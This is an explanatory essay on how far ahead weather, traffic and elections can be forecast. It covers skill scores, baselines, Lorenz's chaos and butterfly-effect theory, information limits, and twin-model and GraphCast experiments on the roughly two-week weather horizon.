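# Can greater intelligence predict further ahead? Weather, traffic and elections, and the limits of prediction

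## What a forecast horizon is and what would extend it

A forecast is a statement about the future that people can later check against what happened. The study of how far ahead forecasts stay useful is called predictability. Meteorologists did much of the early work on it, and hydrologists and ecologists have since taken it up, but the question arises wherever people plan. They may want to know whether it will rain on a Saturday three weeks from now, how fast cars will be moving on a stretch of motorway in two hours, or who will win next year's election. Forecasts of all these things get worse the further off the event is. Whether a more intelligent forecaster, human or machine, could predict further ahead depends on what makes the forecasts get worse.

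The interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about is its lead time: three weeks, two hours, a year. Measuring the error at each lead time does not settle how far ahead a forecaster can see, because some things are easy. Anyone can predict clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, to borrow an example from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists that publishes a guide to checking forecasts. So forecasters compare their work with a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no insight. Common baselines are random chance, "no change" (meteorologists call it persistence) and the long-run average for the place and season (climatology). Skill is the improvement over the baseline:

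skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one only as good as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. The predictive horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast is no better than its baseline, though in practice people often use a stricter threshold.

According to *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024), putting a number on a horizon requires first choosing something to check the forecast against, a scoring function, and a tolerance for error. The paper calls the result the "forecast limit" and uses "forecast horizon" for the whole period a forecast covers, though terms vary between fields. A claim like "weather is predictable for ten days" leaves out most of these choices.

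### Scoring a forecast

The Joint Working Group's guide lists ten daily temperature forecasts with errors of 6, 2, −3, 2, 4, 3, 1, −2, −4 and −1 degrees Celsius. The mean error of 0.8 degrees looks excellent only because positive and negative errors cancel. The mean absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2.8 degrees. The mean of the squared errors is 10, and its square root, the root-mean-square error, is 3.2 degrees. This measure gives large errors more weight.

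Turning these numbers into a measure of skill requires a baseline. Suppose the long-run average is 14 degrees and the baseline is to forecast 14 every day. Its mean squared error over the ten days is 50.8, so the skill of the forecasts is 1 − 10/50.8, or about 0.80. A baseline of "same as yesterday" does better, with a mean squared error of 27.7 over the nine days that have a previous day in the data. The forecasts have a mean squared error of 7.1 on those days, so the same forecasts have a skill of only 0.74 against this baseline.

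The usual score for weather maps is the anomaly correlation. To calculate it, one subtracts the long-run average at each point on the map from both the forecast and the observations, then correlates the two sets of differences. Without the subtraction, a forecaster would get credit for knowing that winter is cold. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tells users that when the score is below 0.6, the predicted positions of large weather systems are no longer useful for forecasting.

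That threshold came from experience, as ECMWF (2015) explains in an older edition of its guide, but it can be interpreted with a little algebra. If the forecast and observed departures have the same typical size *A*, the forecasts have no overall bias, and *r* is the anomaly correlation, then the mean squared error is 2*A*²(1 − *r*). Always forecasting the average gives *A*², so the two are equal at *r* = 0.5. At 0.6 the typical error is about 0.89*A*, only a tenth smaller than the error from forecasting the average. At zero it is 1.41*A*, or 41% larger, so a single forecast run far enough ahead is worse than forecasting the average. This is one reason why forecasters run an ensemble of forecasts from slightly different starting states and average them. When the forecasts disagree, their average stays close to the climatology. The anomaly correlation is insensitive to bias, so forecasts that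 are too warm everywhere can still score well.

An election forecast needs a different score, because the outcome is a yes or a no and a sensible forecast is a probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

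If the chance is 70% and nobody can find out more, the best possible forecaster's squared error over many such events averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no amount of ability can reduce that to zero. If 70% is also how often such events happen in general, the baseline scores 0.21 too, so the best possible forecaster has no skill relative to it. A single election is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's ability, and the Joint Working Group recommends judging probabilities only in sets.

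Comparisons of Brier scores can also mislead if they mix medians with means. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes that experts hired by the forecasting site Metaculus are well ahead of language models, citing scores of 0.0225 for the experts and 0.1352 for o3, an OpenAI model of that year. But 0.0225 is the experts' median, the score for putting 85% on the right answer. Their mean over the same 157 questions was 0.1573, presumably because some confident forecasts went badly wrong. If o3's figure is a mean, as Brier scores normally are, o3 did better than the experts on average.

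### One system, many horizons

Meteorologists often test forecasts on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up, because a map of this height shows the large highs and lows. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) applies the 0.6 threshold to this height and finds a horizon of about 10 days for ECMWF's model. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) measures how long forecasts that ECMWF issued in 2012 and 2013 beat climatology by a statistically significant margin. In the Northern Hemisphere, a single forecast did so for 17 days and the ensemble for 22. These older forecasts have about twice the horizon because beating climatology is an easier test than the 0.6 threshold. In the Southern Hemisphere the single forecast lasted longer than the ensemble, 21.5 days against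 19, but the two were scored with different functions, and gaps of this size are weak evidence of a real difference.

A single set of forecasts can also have different horizons, depending on the test used. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) retrospectively forecast the weather of 2020 from starting states they had tuned using the weather that followed, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. The horizon is 27.5 days if the test is an anomaly correlation of 0.6, and 33 days if it is a statistically detectable advantage over forecasts from untuned starting states.

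The horizon depends at least as much on the quantity being forecast. Buizza and Leutbecher found a horizon of 23 days for northern temperatures about a kilometre and a half up, and 17 days for the west–east wind at the same height. Kieu (2024) points out in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the familiar two-week limit for weather traditionally refers to the height at which the air pressure is 500 hectopascals. He gives a limit of one to two days for rain from thunderstorms and similar small systems.

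Three weeks ahead, a week's total rainfall is easier to forecast than rain on a particular day. In the AI Weather Quest, a contest that ECMWF opened in August 2025, teams forecast rainfall, temperature and pressure for whole weeks, three and four weeks ahead. Each team spreads its probability over five bands that have been equally common in the past, so the climatological baseline gives each band 20% (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, *The AI Weather Quest*, 2026). ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026) lists 18 teams eligible for the overall score at four weeks in the winter of 2025–26, and only 7 of them did better than climatology.

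How far ahead a motorway traffic model appears to predict depends almost entirely on the baseline it is compared with. "No change" is a weak baseline at two hours, since rush hour may have started or ended in between. *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (2017), which presents a traffic-forecasting model, includes a stronger one that predicts this Wednesday's speeds from the average of the last four Wednesdays. That average ignores current traffic, so it does not become less accurate when the lead time grows a little. A model that has learned only the weekly pattern could beat "no change" days ahead without ever beating the weekly average. This is a real possibility, because *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning* (2025) concludes that at long lead times traffic models should prioritize repeating patterns over the sequence of recent readings. Its models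 had trouble with holidays, which break the pattern. Researchers also disagree on what counts as long-term. Some draw the line at one hour, but *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting* (2020) objects that this is a single step with hourly data.

The baseline for an election forecast could be a coin toss, the rate at which incumbents usually win, or today's polls carried forward unchanged. A forecaster can be much more accurate than a coin toss and still be no more accurate than the polls.

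### Practical and intrinsic limits

All these horizons describe practical predictability, which is how far ahead one can forecast with the observations and models available now. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead one could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect observations. Zhang and colleagues think nothing can extend the intrinsic limit, while better instruments and methods extend the practical one. A more capable forecaster could therefore improve on current forecasts only up to the intrinsic limit. In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) ask how close current forecasts are to that limit and how to determine this.

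The intrinsic limit on how far ahead something can be predicted is hard to determine from a track record, which gives only a lower bound. *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (2026), a paper on electricity supply, points out that a large error can come from a poor model or from a series that is inherently hard to predict, and that the error alone is not enough to tell which. To estimate the limit for weather, meteorologists run a model of the atmosphere twice from almost identical states and time how long the two runs take to become as different as two randomly chosen days. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. Nobody has equations for roads or elections as well tested as those for the atmosphere, so their intrinsic limits are even harder to estimate.

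A practical forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Initial-condition error is the difference between the true present state and the state the forecast starts from. It can come from a faulty speed detector or a poll that misjudges what voters think today. Model error comes from wrong or missing rules for how the system changes, such as a bad account of how queues spread or how opinion moves during a campaign. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) reports that initial-condition error in the atmosphere grows roughly exponentially, while model error at first grows as a polynomial, a sum of powers of the elapsed time.

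In a real forecast, errors in the starting state are hard to separate from errors in the model, as an experiment by Vonich and Hakim shows. They tuned the starting states using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and cut its error at ten days by 86%. If the tuning had only corrected errors in the starting states, it should have helped another good model about as much, but in Pangu-Weather the largest reduction in error was 21%, at day four. Some of the tuning was evidently compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

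### What a more capable forecaster would have more of

"Greater intelligence" in a forecaster can mean more observations, more computation, or better inference from the same observations. Much of the progress in weather forecasting came with the first two, though people tend to think of the third when they imagine a superhuman forecaster. Zhang and colleagues note that forecasts have improved more in the Southern Hemisphere than in the Northern. That gain came mostly from more observations, because satellites now cover the south, where ground stations are sparse. More computation allows, among other things, a finer grid. *Horizontal resolution impact on short- and long-range forecast error* compares how errors grow in ECMWF forecasts across a more than eightfold range of resolution.

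The clearest example of better inference comes from Buizza and Leutbecher, who subtracted from each forecast the errors that ECMWF's model typically made at that place, season and lead time. This extended the horizon for tropical temperature from 12.5 days to 22, without new measurements of the current weather or a better model. The entry that led the AI Weather Quest in its first two rounds similarly reprocesses ECMWF's forecasts. Talib and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed the original forecasts for all three quantities at both lead times.

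Better inference can mean less bias, less random noise or more information about the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses these three parts to break down the gains in Brier score of language models trained to forecast under different reward formulas. The model trained on the Brier score gained most from information, while a comparatively large share of the gain for one trained on a logarithmic score came from reduced noise. The difference matters for the horizon because removing bias and noise can bring a bad forecaster up to the baseline, but only information about the outcome can take anyone past it.

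Most evidence doesn't separate the three meanings. Zhang and colleagues credit decades of better weather forecasts jointly to computing power, improved models, more observations and better ways of feeding observations into the models. ECMWF's guide explains its own record in much the same way. These factors are hard to separate because each depends on the others. A finer grid starts from guesswork at small scales if the observations are coarse, and extra observations are of little use without the computing power to process them. Even the bias correction relied on 500 reruns of past forecasts for each starting date, drawn from twenty years of archived weather, so it needed computation and old observations as well as a good idea.

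The available kinds of evidence differ in how far they get around this. Theory can establish whether a system has a finite horizon however small the first error is, but only for equations simple enough to analyse. In a simulation, researchers can make the model perfect by definition and change only the starting error, which no working forecaster can do, but their findings are about the simulated world. Track records come from the real world, but they combine all the causes of progress and cannot show how much further someone might get. Contests come closest to isolating inference, since everybody answers the same questions at the same time, and they are the most direct test of whether extra ability helps less as the lead time grows. Entrants may still look up different facts and use very different amounts of computing, and if they all fail at some lead time, the cause may be a limit on how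 predictable the world is or a limit in the entrants' abilities.

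## The theory of error growth

Most later work on the limits of weather prediction builds on an argument by Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) considers a system that follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, as temperatures and winds do. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences between states stayed small, the system would roughly repeat its past from then on. The weather does not appear to do this. Small differences must therefore grow, and two states that no instrument can tell apart will eventually lead to quite different weather.

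Lorenz illustrates how errors grow with sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. If a number is below one half, the next number is double it. If it is above one half, the next number is 2 minus double it. Starting from 0.2, the sequence alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.201, it runs 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, and the gap between the two sequences doubles at every step. By the ninth step one sequence is at 0.4 and the other at 0.912. The rule involves no chance, but a forecaster who knew the starting number only to within a thousandth would have no useful forecast by the ninth step.

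### What precision buys

In chaotic systems of this kind, a small error grows on average by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

Here λ (lambda) is the growth rate. To find the horizon, set error(t) equal to the largest error the forecaster will tolerate and solve for the time:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ error(0))

The error doubling time is ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 0.69/λ. If it is two days, halving the initial error extends the horizon by two days. Cutting the error to a thousandth is nearly the same as halving it ten times, so it adds about twenty days, and cutting it to a millionth adds about forty. Improving temperature instruments from an accuracy of 1 degree to half a degree adds two days, and so does improving them from 0.002 degrees to 0.001. Under this law the horizon has no upper limit, but every further two days requires halving the error again.

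The law holds only while the error is small. The error stops growing once the forecast differs from reality as much as two randomly chosen days differ from each other. The growth rate is also an average. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses Lorenz's 1963 equations to show that a cluster of nearby starting points barely spreads from some states but scatters quickly from others. He writes that the horizon for day-to-day weather may average around two weeks but is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

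AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, illustrates error growth with a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres apart on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *d*, the ball hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the curved surface faces in a slightly different direction. The two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius, and the bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, it is off by at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d*. Here 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

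Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows about 244 million times (5¹²) in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk might miss it. Knowing the ball's starting position more precisely would not help much, because under quantum mechanics its velocity would then be less certain, and its path would become unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

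A player who knew the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Knowing it ten thousand times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add fewer than six more. AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but only by designing better cameras or more precise machining methods. Better reasoning would not help, because the rules are school geometry, which the player already knows.

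### When smaller scales lose predictability faster

Under the exponential law, a better measurement always makes it possible to predict further ahead. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that this is not true of the atmosphere, because it contains motions of many sizes. He explained the idea in a 1972 talk, which Palmer summarizes. Errors in the position and strength of a large low-pressure system double roughly every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the turbulent eddies inside the clouds double faster still. These motions affect one another, so an error that starts in an eddy spreads to the cloud and eventually to the whole weather system.

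Palmer gives an example in which the observations are perfect, but the forecasting model divides the air into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days, and a bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. The model now represents smaller motions, but errors in the motions it still leaves out grow twice as fast as before, so the change adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so even infinitely small boxes would give only 14 days.

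How quickly the gains shrink depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. This division is the energy spectrum. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of the motion halves, and *E*(*k*) the kinetic energy per unit of wavenumber. The units of *k* are 1/m and those of *E* are m³/s², so there is only one way to combine them into a time:

τ(k) = 1 ÷ √(k³ × E(k))

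Durran, Weyn and Gingrich (2017), in *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth*, take this to be the time an error needs to spread from one scale to the next, twice as large. If the energy falls off as *k* to the power −*p*, each halving of scale multiplies the time by 2^((p−3)/2). For small-scale motions in the atmosphere *p* is about 5/3, and the factor is 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. An error that starts at an infinitely small scale has to climb through all the scales in turn, and the times add up to

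1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the largest one. If errors took five days to cross the largest scale, a figure chosen only for illustration, the horizon could never exceed 13.5 days. The first five terms already supply 12.2 of them, so the forecaster would get nine-tenths of the possible horizon from detail only sixteen times finer than the largest scale. Perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add little more than a day.

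In the strict sense, "butterfly effect" refers to this cap. Popular accounts use the phrase for any sensitivity to small causes, an idea older than Lorenz. Durran and colleagues quote W. S. Franklin, who wrote in 1898 that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might divert a storm from Philadelphia to New York. Under the exponential law, cutting the initial error by the same factor each time would extend the forecast by the same amount. In the thunderstorms that Durran and colleagues simulated, cutting the error to a fifth extended the forecast by 50 minutes, and cutting it to a fifth again added only 20.

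A steeper spectrum leaves the small motions with less energy, so their errors grow more slowly. With a slope of −7/3 the factor is 0.79 and the sum is 4.8. With a slope of −3 the factor is 1, so every scale takes equally long and the sum grows without limit. Lorenz therefore expected no finite horizon at −3. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, reran his model and found that the times still shrink by about 3% with each halving. In direct simulations of the flow they shrank by about 15%. Either rate is enough to make the horizon finite. Leung and colleagues could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz.

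The atmosphere's energy spectrum has both slopes, roughly −3 for large weather systems and −5/3 for smaller ones. Leung and colleagues argue that the slope at the small-scale end decides whether the prediction horizon is finite, and therefore that the atmosphere's horizon is finite. In a doctoral thesis, Leung finds that the steeper −3 range still strongly damps the fast error growth at the larger end of the −5/3 range, so this growth may not appear in global weather models until they resolve motions a few kilometres across.

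### How a system without chance can have a finite horizon

The equations of fluid motion contain no randomness, so a forecaster who knew the present with no error could in principle forecast indefinitely. Palmer reconciles this with the finite horizon by treating an error of exactly zero as a special case. Making the error ever smaller does not extend the forecast without limit.

For a fluid that moves in only two dimensions, mathematicians have proved the reverse, that a small enough first error allows a forecast as far ahead as one likes. Leung and colleagues reconcile this with Lorenz. The proof limits the later error to some multiple of the first, and the multiple depends on how sharply the wind varies from place to place. If the slope is shallower than −3, each finer layer of eddies adds to that variation, and the multiple grows exponentially as the model takes in more detail. Confining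 the first error to smaller eddies shrinks it far more slowly than the multiple grows, so the limit on the later error gets looser. The limit becomes useful only at the tiny scales where the air's viscosity smooths out the flow, and atmospheric models are too coarse to reach those scales by a factor of at least ten million. The horizon is therefore finite in practice. Nobody has a proof either way for three-dimensional fluids like the atmosphere, and Palmer connects the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved million-dollar problems.

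### Disputes over Lorenz's model

Shen (2024) traces the two-week limit, usually credited to Lorenz's 1969 paper, to the Mintz–Arakawa model, a computer model of the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. A limit extrapolated this way depends on the size of the initial error, and under the exponential law, halving that error would extend the limit by five days. The limit Lorenz derived in 1969 is of a different kind because no reduction in the initial error can extend it, although Leung and colleagues note that his model also gave slightly over two weeks.

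Shen and others also object to the 1969 model. In Vonich and Hakim's summary of the criticism, the model illustrates chaos well but is a poor way to estimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because it leaves out dissipation and baroclinic instability, the process by which contrasts between warm and cold air feed storms. They add that Lorenz acknowledged this in 1996. The main objection, in Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for the −5/3 slope, when −3 fits both theory and observations better at the scale of large weather systems. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in a frictionless two-dimensional fluid, interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable, the opposite of Lorenz's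 picture.

The model has done better than this list of omissions suggests. Durran and colleagues note that it also leaves out thunderstorms and regional differences. But when they gave it starting errors of about 1% at every scale, it predicted error growth similar to that in a 100-member ensemble of detailed forecasts for snowstorms on the American east coast. Leung and colleagues also cite Rotunno and Snyder's finding that the horizon depends much more on the slope of the spectrum than on which equations of motion one uses. The general result, that fast-growing errors at small scales limit the horizon, therefore seems more reliable than any number the model produced.

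Scientists also disagree about whether an actual butterfly could affect the weather. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that it could not, because molecular dissipation would wipe out so small a disturbance before it could grow. Palmer (2024), in a reply also titled *Butterfly effects*, calls their model plausible but heuristic, and points to recent work suggesting that even the motions of single molecules could affect large-scale flow within a finite time. The answer makes little difference to forecasting. If the −5/3 slope held at all scales below 1,000 kilometres, scales smaller than one kilometre would account for about 1% of the horizon, or about three hours in two weeks.

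Small errors in large weather systems are a more practical problem. Durran and colleagues point out that these errors spread quickly down to the smallest scales and then back up, so they end up looking like errors that began there. Large systems also have stronger winds, so a small percentage error in them can matter as much as a larger one at small scales. With a −5/3 slope, a 10% error in motions 200 to 400 kilometres across is about as large in absolute terms as a 50% error in motions 2 to 4 kilometres across. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts. If they are right, forecasters could gain more at present from measuring large systems slightly better than from trying to observe individual gusts.

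### What better inference can and cannot do

The growth rate λ is a property of the atmosphere, so a cleverer forecaster cannot change it. One might still hope that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work out from ordinary observations what the instruments missed. A theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality limits how far this can go. It uses mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much knowing *Y* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be the future weather, *Y* everything the forecaster has observed, and *Z* a forecast worked out from *Y*. Then

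I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A forecast cannot contain more information about the future than the observations behind it. Someone who already has the observations, *Y*, learns nothing more about the future, *X*, from a forecast, *Z*, computed from them. *Y* and *Z* together therefore contain exactly as much information about *X* as *Y* alone. They also contain at least as much as *Z* alone, so *Z* cannot contain more than *Y*. This holds for any method and any amount of computation.

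Error growth can also be measured in bits. If errors double every two days, a forecaster needs one more bit of precision about the starting state for every two days of extra horizon, for each independent way in which the error can grow. Each bounce in the pinball game uses up 2.3 bits, so twelve bounces use up about 28, which is enough to narrow down a position from the radius of a disk to the width of an atom.

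The inequality limits a forecaster to the information in the observations, but those observations may contain more information than anyone has extracted. Judd and Smith (2001) cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems with smooth rules and a finite number of variables. With a perfect model and noise-free readings of one variable, a forecaster can generally recover the complete state from a finite number of readings, because the other variables affect the one being measured. The theorem does not provide a practical method for the atmosphere, which has a vast number of variables, and real instruments always add noise. But it shows why a forecaster who combines today's readings with those of the past week can learn more about today's conditions than from today's readings alone.

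Better inference can also improve the rules in the forecasting model. Suppose the model adds fresh error at a steady rate *m*, and this error then grows like any other. The total is

error(t) = (error(0) + m/λ) × e^(λt) − m/λ

If errors double every two days, the starting error is 1% of the tolerance, and the model adds another 1% of the tolerance each day, the forecast horizon is 9.5 days. Perfect observations with the same model would extend it to 10.3 days, and a perfect model with the same observations would extend it to 13.3. With these made-up numbers, someone who perfected the model would gain over four times as many days as someone who removed every measurement error. With a good enough model and poor enough instruments, removing the measurement errors would gain more.

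For real weather forecasts, Orrell (2002) discusses two measures that conflict on where error comes from. By the first, which uses the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, it comes mainly from the starting state. By the second, which combines wind and temperature, much more of it comes from the model. He argues that they cannot both be right, since errors in wind and temperature eventually affect the height too. Knowing the main source of error would help decide where to spend money, and it bears on how much room is left for better inference.

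A forecaster with more information can still make worse forecasts if it uses the information badly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow, large-scale variables and 256 fast, small-scale ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on everything in full detail, even though the fully informed networks had at least as much information about the future. The networks given less data had learned how the small scales affect the large ones on average, without reproducing the small scales' rapid error growth.

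### What theory leaves open

Lorenz's 1963 argument shows that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, but not how far ahead that limit is. Lorenz wrote then that it could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries". Lorenz (1975) repeats that the theory "says nothing about the rate of decay", and Lorenz (1982) notes that most estimates come from comparing model runs instead. The 1969 argument gives a number, but it depends on a spectrum, a set of equations and several simplifications that other meteorologists dispute.

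For traffic and elections, even the form of the law is uncertain. But if two situations looked the same within the accuracy of the observations and then turned out differently, no method using only those observations could have predicted both correctly. Lorenz's 1963 paper makes this argument and notes that it does not depend on whether the system is deterministic, so it applies to traffic and elections too. Road detectors record thousands of weekday mornings, and two that look alike at seven o'clock may differ completely by eight because of a crash. Countries hold far too few national elections for anyone to find such pairs.

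A crash also suggests a different kind of error growth, in which new shocks keep arriving from outside and do not build on the first error at all. If the shocks are random and independent, the squared error grows in proportion to time:

error(t)² = error(0)² + s²t

where *s* measures the size of the shocks. Under this law, a forecaster whose first error is a tenth of the tolerance would extend the horizon by only 1% by removing that error completely. The exponential law would reward the same achievement with an unlimited horizon. Theory alone cannot tell which of the two comes closer to describing a motorway or an electorate, and if it is the second, a forecaster could see much further only by anticipating the shocks themselves.

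## Simulation experiments on the limit of weather prediction

Meteorologists can't rerun the real atmosphere with one gust changed, so they estimate its intrinsic predictability by running a model twice from almost identical states and measuring how long the two runs take to become unrelated.

In an identical-twin experiment, one run of a model stands for the real weather and another for the forecast. If errors grow more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere, the experiment will overestimate how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

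Vonich and Hakim credit the original two-week limit to early work of this kind by Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 reported the five-day doubling time behind it. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes two scientists who thought the limit was longer. The climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky concluded from experiments that large weather systems are predictable for at least three weeks, and Lorenz later held that "some weather elements are predictable more than a month in advance".

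### Twins in finer models

Most of the older global models had grids too coarse to simulate thunderstorms, where small errors grow fastest, and used a formula for their average effect instead. Simulating thunderstorms directly requires grid boxes no more than a few kilometres wide. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, ran twin simulations with a global model on a 4-kilometre grid. For the first two days the errors grew through thunderstorms and other fairly small systems, much as Lorenz's theory predicts for an energy spectrum with a slope of −5/3. But the limits of prediction also varied with height and differed between the part of the wind that spreads outwards and the part that rotates, which doesn't happen in Lorenz's simple turbulence.

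Judt (2020), in *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, went back to the same simulation and found that the tropics are predictable for longer than the other two zones. The large-scale processes that later amplify errors are weaker in the tropics, even though the thunderstorms there are the most vigorous. Selz (2019) used a coarser model and added random variation to its thunderstorm formula to make up for the grid's missing detail. In Vonich and Hakim's summary of this work, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

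Judt concludes that current forecasts fall short of the limit, especially in the tropics, and suggests replacing the thunderstorm formulas with models fine enough to simulate the storms. That would reduce model error, so tropical forecasts can get somewhat closer to the limit without any new observations.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much forecasters would gain from a better starting state. They ran ECMWF's operational model, which has a 9-kilometre grid, for 20 days from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. They then ran ten more with differences a tenth as large. They also used an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, but could run only one pair of forecasts. They argue that even one pair is informative, because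 each hemisphere contains five to ten large weather systems at any time.

The forecasts that started on 24 December 2015 are an example of lost predictability. Fifteen days later, most of northern Europe was more than 5 degrees colder than usual, which the main forecast missed. One of the forecasts with the reduced differences had northern Europe slightly warmer than usual and put extreme cold over most of the United States, where the real temperatures were normal or a little high. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the main forecast differed from the real weather. Their starting states differed by much less than the errors in ECMWF's starting states, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that any future observing system will make the errors that small.

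The simulation experiments suggest that a tenfold cut in initial error would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes by up to five days, from about 10 to about 15. Forecasts of thunderstorms would gain much less. A tenfold increase in error takes a little more than three doublings, so a gain of five days means that errors double about every day and a half. If errors of every size grew exponentially at this rate, each further tenfold cut would add another five days.

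### Where the gains run out

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested this on ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started it from 26 June 2021, a date with many thunderstorms over North America, and used ten sizes of starting error, from the uncertainty in current forecasts down to a thousandth of that. They ran each set of forecasts for 45 days on a 20-kilometre grid and on coarser ones. They measured the horizon as the time until the energy in the wind differences between runs reached a quarter of its final level, which is when the typical difference is half its final size.

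Cutting the starting error by a given proportion extended the forecast horizon by about the same amount each time, until the error reached about a tenth of today's. Further cuts extended the horizon by less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Selz, Riemer and Craig had earlier estimated that the gains would start to shrink at the same error level. Cutting today's starting errors tenfold would therefore achieve most of the possible gain.

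The gains shrink because small errors grow differently from large ones. In the account that Selz and Craig use, tiny errors first multiply inside thunderstorms and other rain systems, until after 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two runs no longer match. Winds flowing out of the storms and waves in the surrounding air then spread the differences over a wider area. Finally, the differences grow within the large weather systems. The starting errors in today's forecasts are so large that they skip to this last stage. With ICON on a 2.5-kilometre grid and the smallest starting error, the energy in the differences grew about a hundred thousandfold in the first 12 hours. After two days the error was doubling about once a day, as it does in ordinary forecasts.

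The estimates of 12 to 13, 15 and 17 days conflict less than they appear to, because they don't all use the same endpoint. Selz and Craig stop counting well before the runs become unrelated, while the 17-day estimate is the time until errors stop growing. All three depend on the assumption that the model's small scales affect its large scales as they do in the real atmosphere.

### A month of skill in hindsight

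Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let a model follow the real weather for much longer than two weeks. They used GraphCast and ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a model.

GraphCast takes two weather maps six hours apart, predicts the map for six hours later, and then uses its own output to predict the next one. Each step is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A computer can trace the forecast's error back through the chain and work out how the error would change if any number in the starting maps were slightly higher or lower. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from ERA5, compared it with the weather that followed, and shifted every number in the direction that reduces the error:

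new state = old state − η × (slope of the error with respect to the state)

Here η sets the size of the shift. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast. They first tried to match only the next two days of weather, then five, then eight, and so on, because the slopes are too irregular to follow if one starts with the whole period.

They tuned 732 starting states, one for midnight and one for noon on every day of 2020, using the two weeks of weather that followed each. Tuning cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The 27.5-day horizon comes from 61 of the dates, for which they used 32 days of later weather. These forecasts had about the same error on day 15 as untuned forecasts had on day 5.

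The tuning uses the weather of the following weeks, so it can show that such a state exists but cannot forecast anything. Vonich and Hakim claim only that the state exists. The tuning also doesn't break the rule that a forecast cannot contain more information than its observations, because the observations here include the outcome.

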